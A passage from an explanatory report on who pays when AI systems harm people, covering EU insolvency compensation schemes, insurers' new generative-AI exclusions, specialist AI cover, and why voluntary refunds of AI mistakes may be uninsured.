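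The Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate people when the liable company is insolvent. It does not require them to, so compensation for a person harmed by a company like Second Sight may depend on where they live.

### What insurers exclude

Insurers have begun to exclude AI systems' mistakes from ordinary business insurance, which a deployer may assume covers them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for claims that arise from almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to use such exclusions. Their main worry was that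 a single faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, the same problem that defeats a common fund.

Some policies do not have these exclusions, and some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform badly. A deployer should check whether such a policy pays the people an AI system affects or only the business that uses it.

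Even a liability policy with no AI exclusion may not pay for reversals. Such policies normally cover what the insured company legally owes to others. If the household has no legal claim for its £120, an energy supplier that moves the household back to its old tariff and refunds the difference does so voluntarily, and the supplier's insurer can refuse to contribute. The supplier would then have to pay for those reversals from its own reserve.
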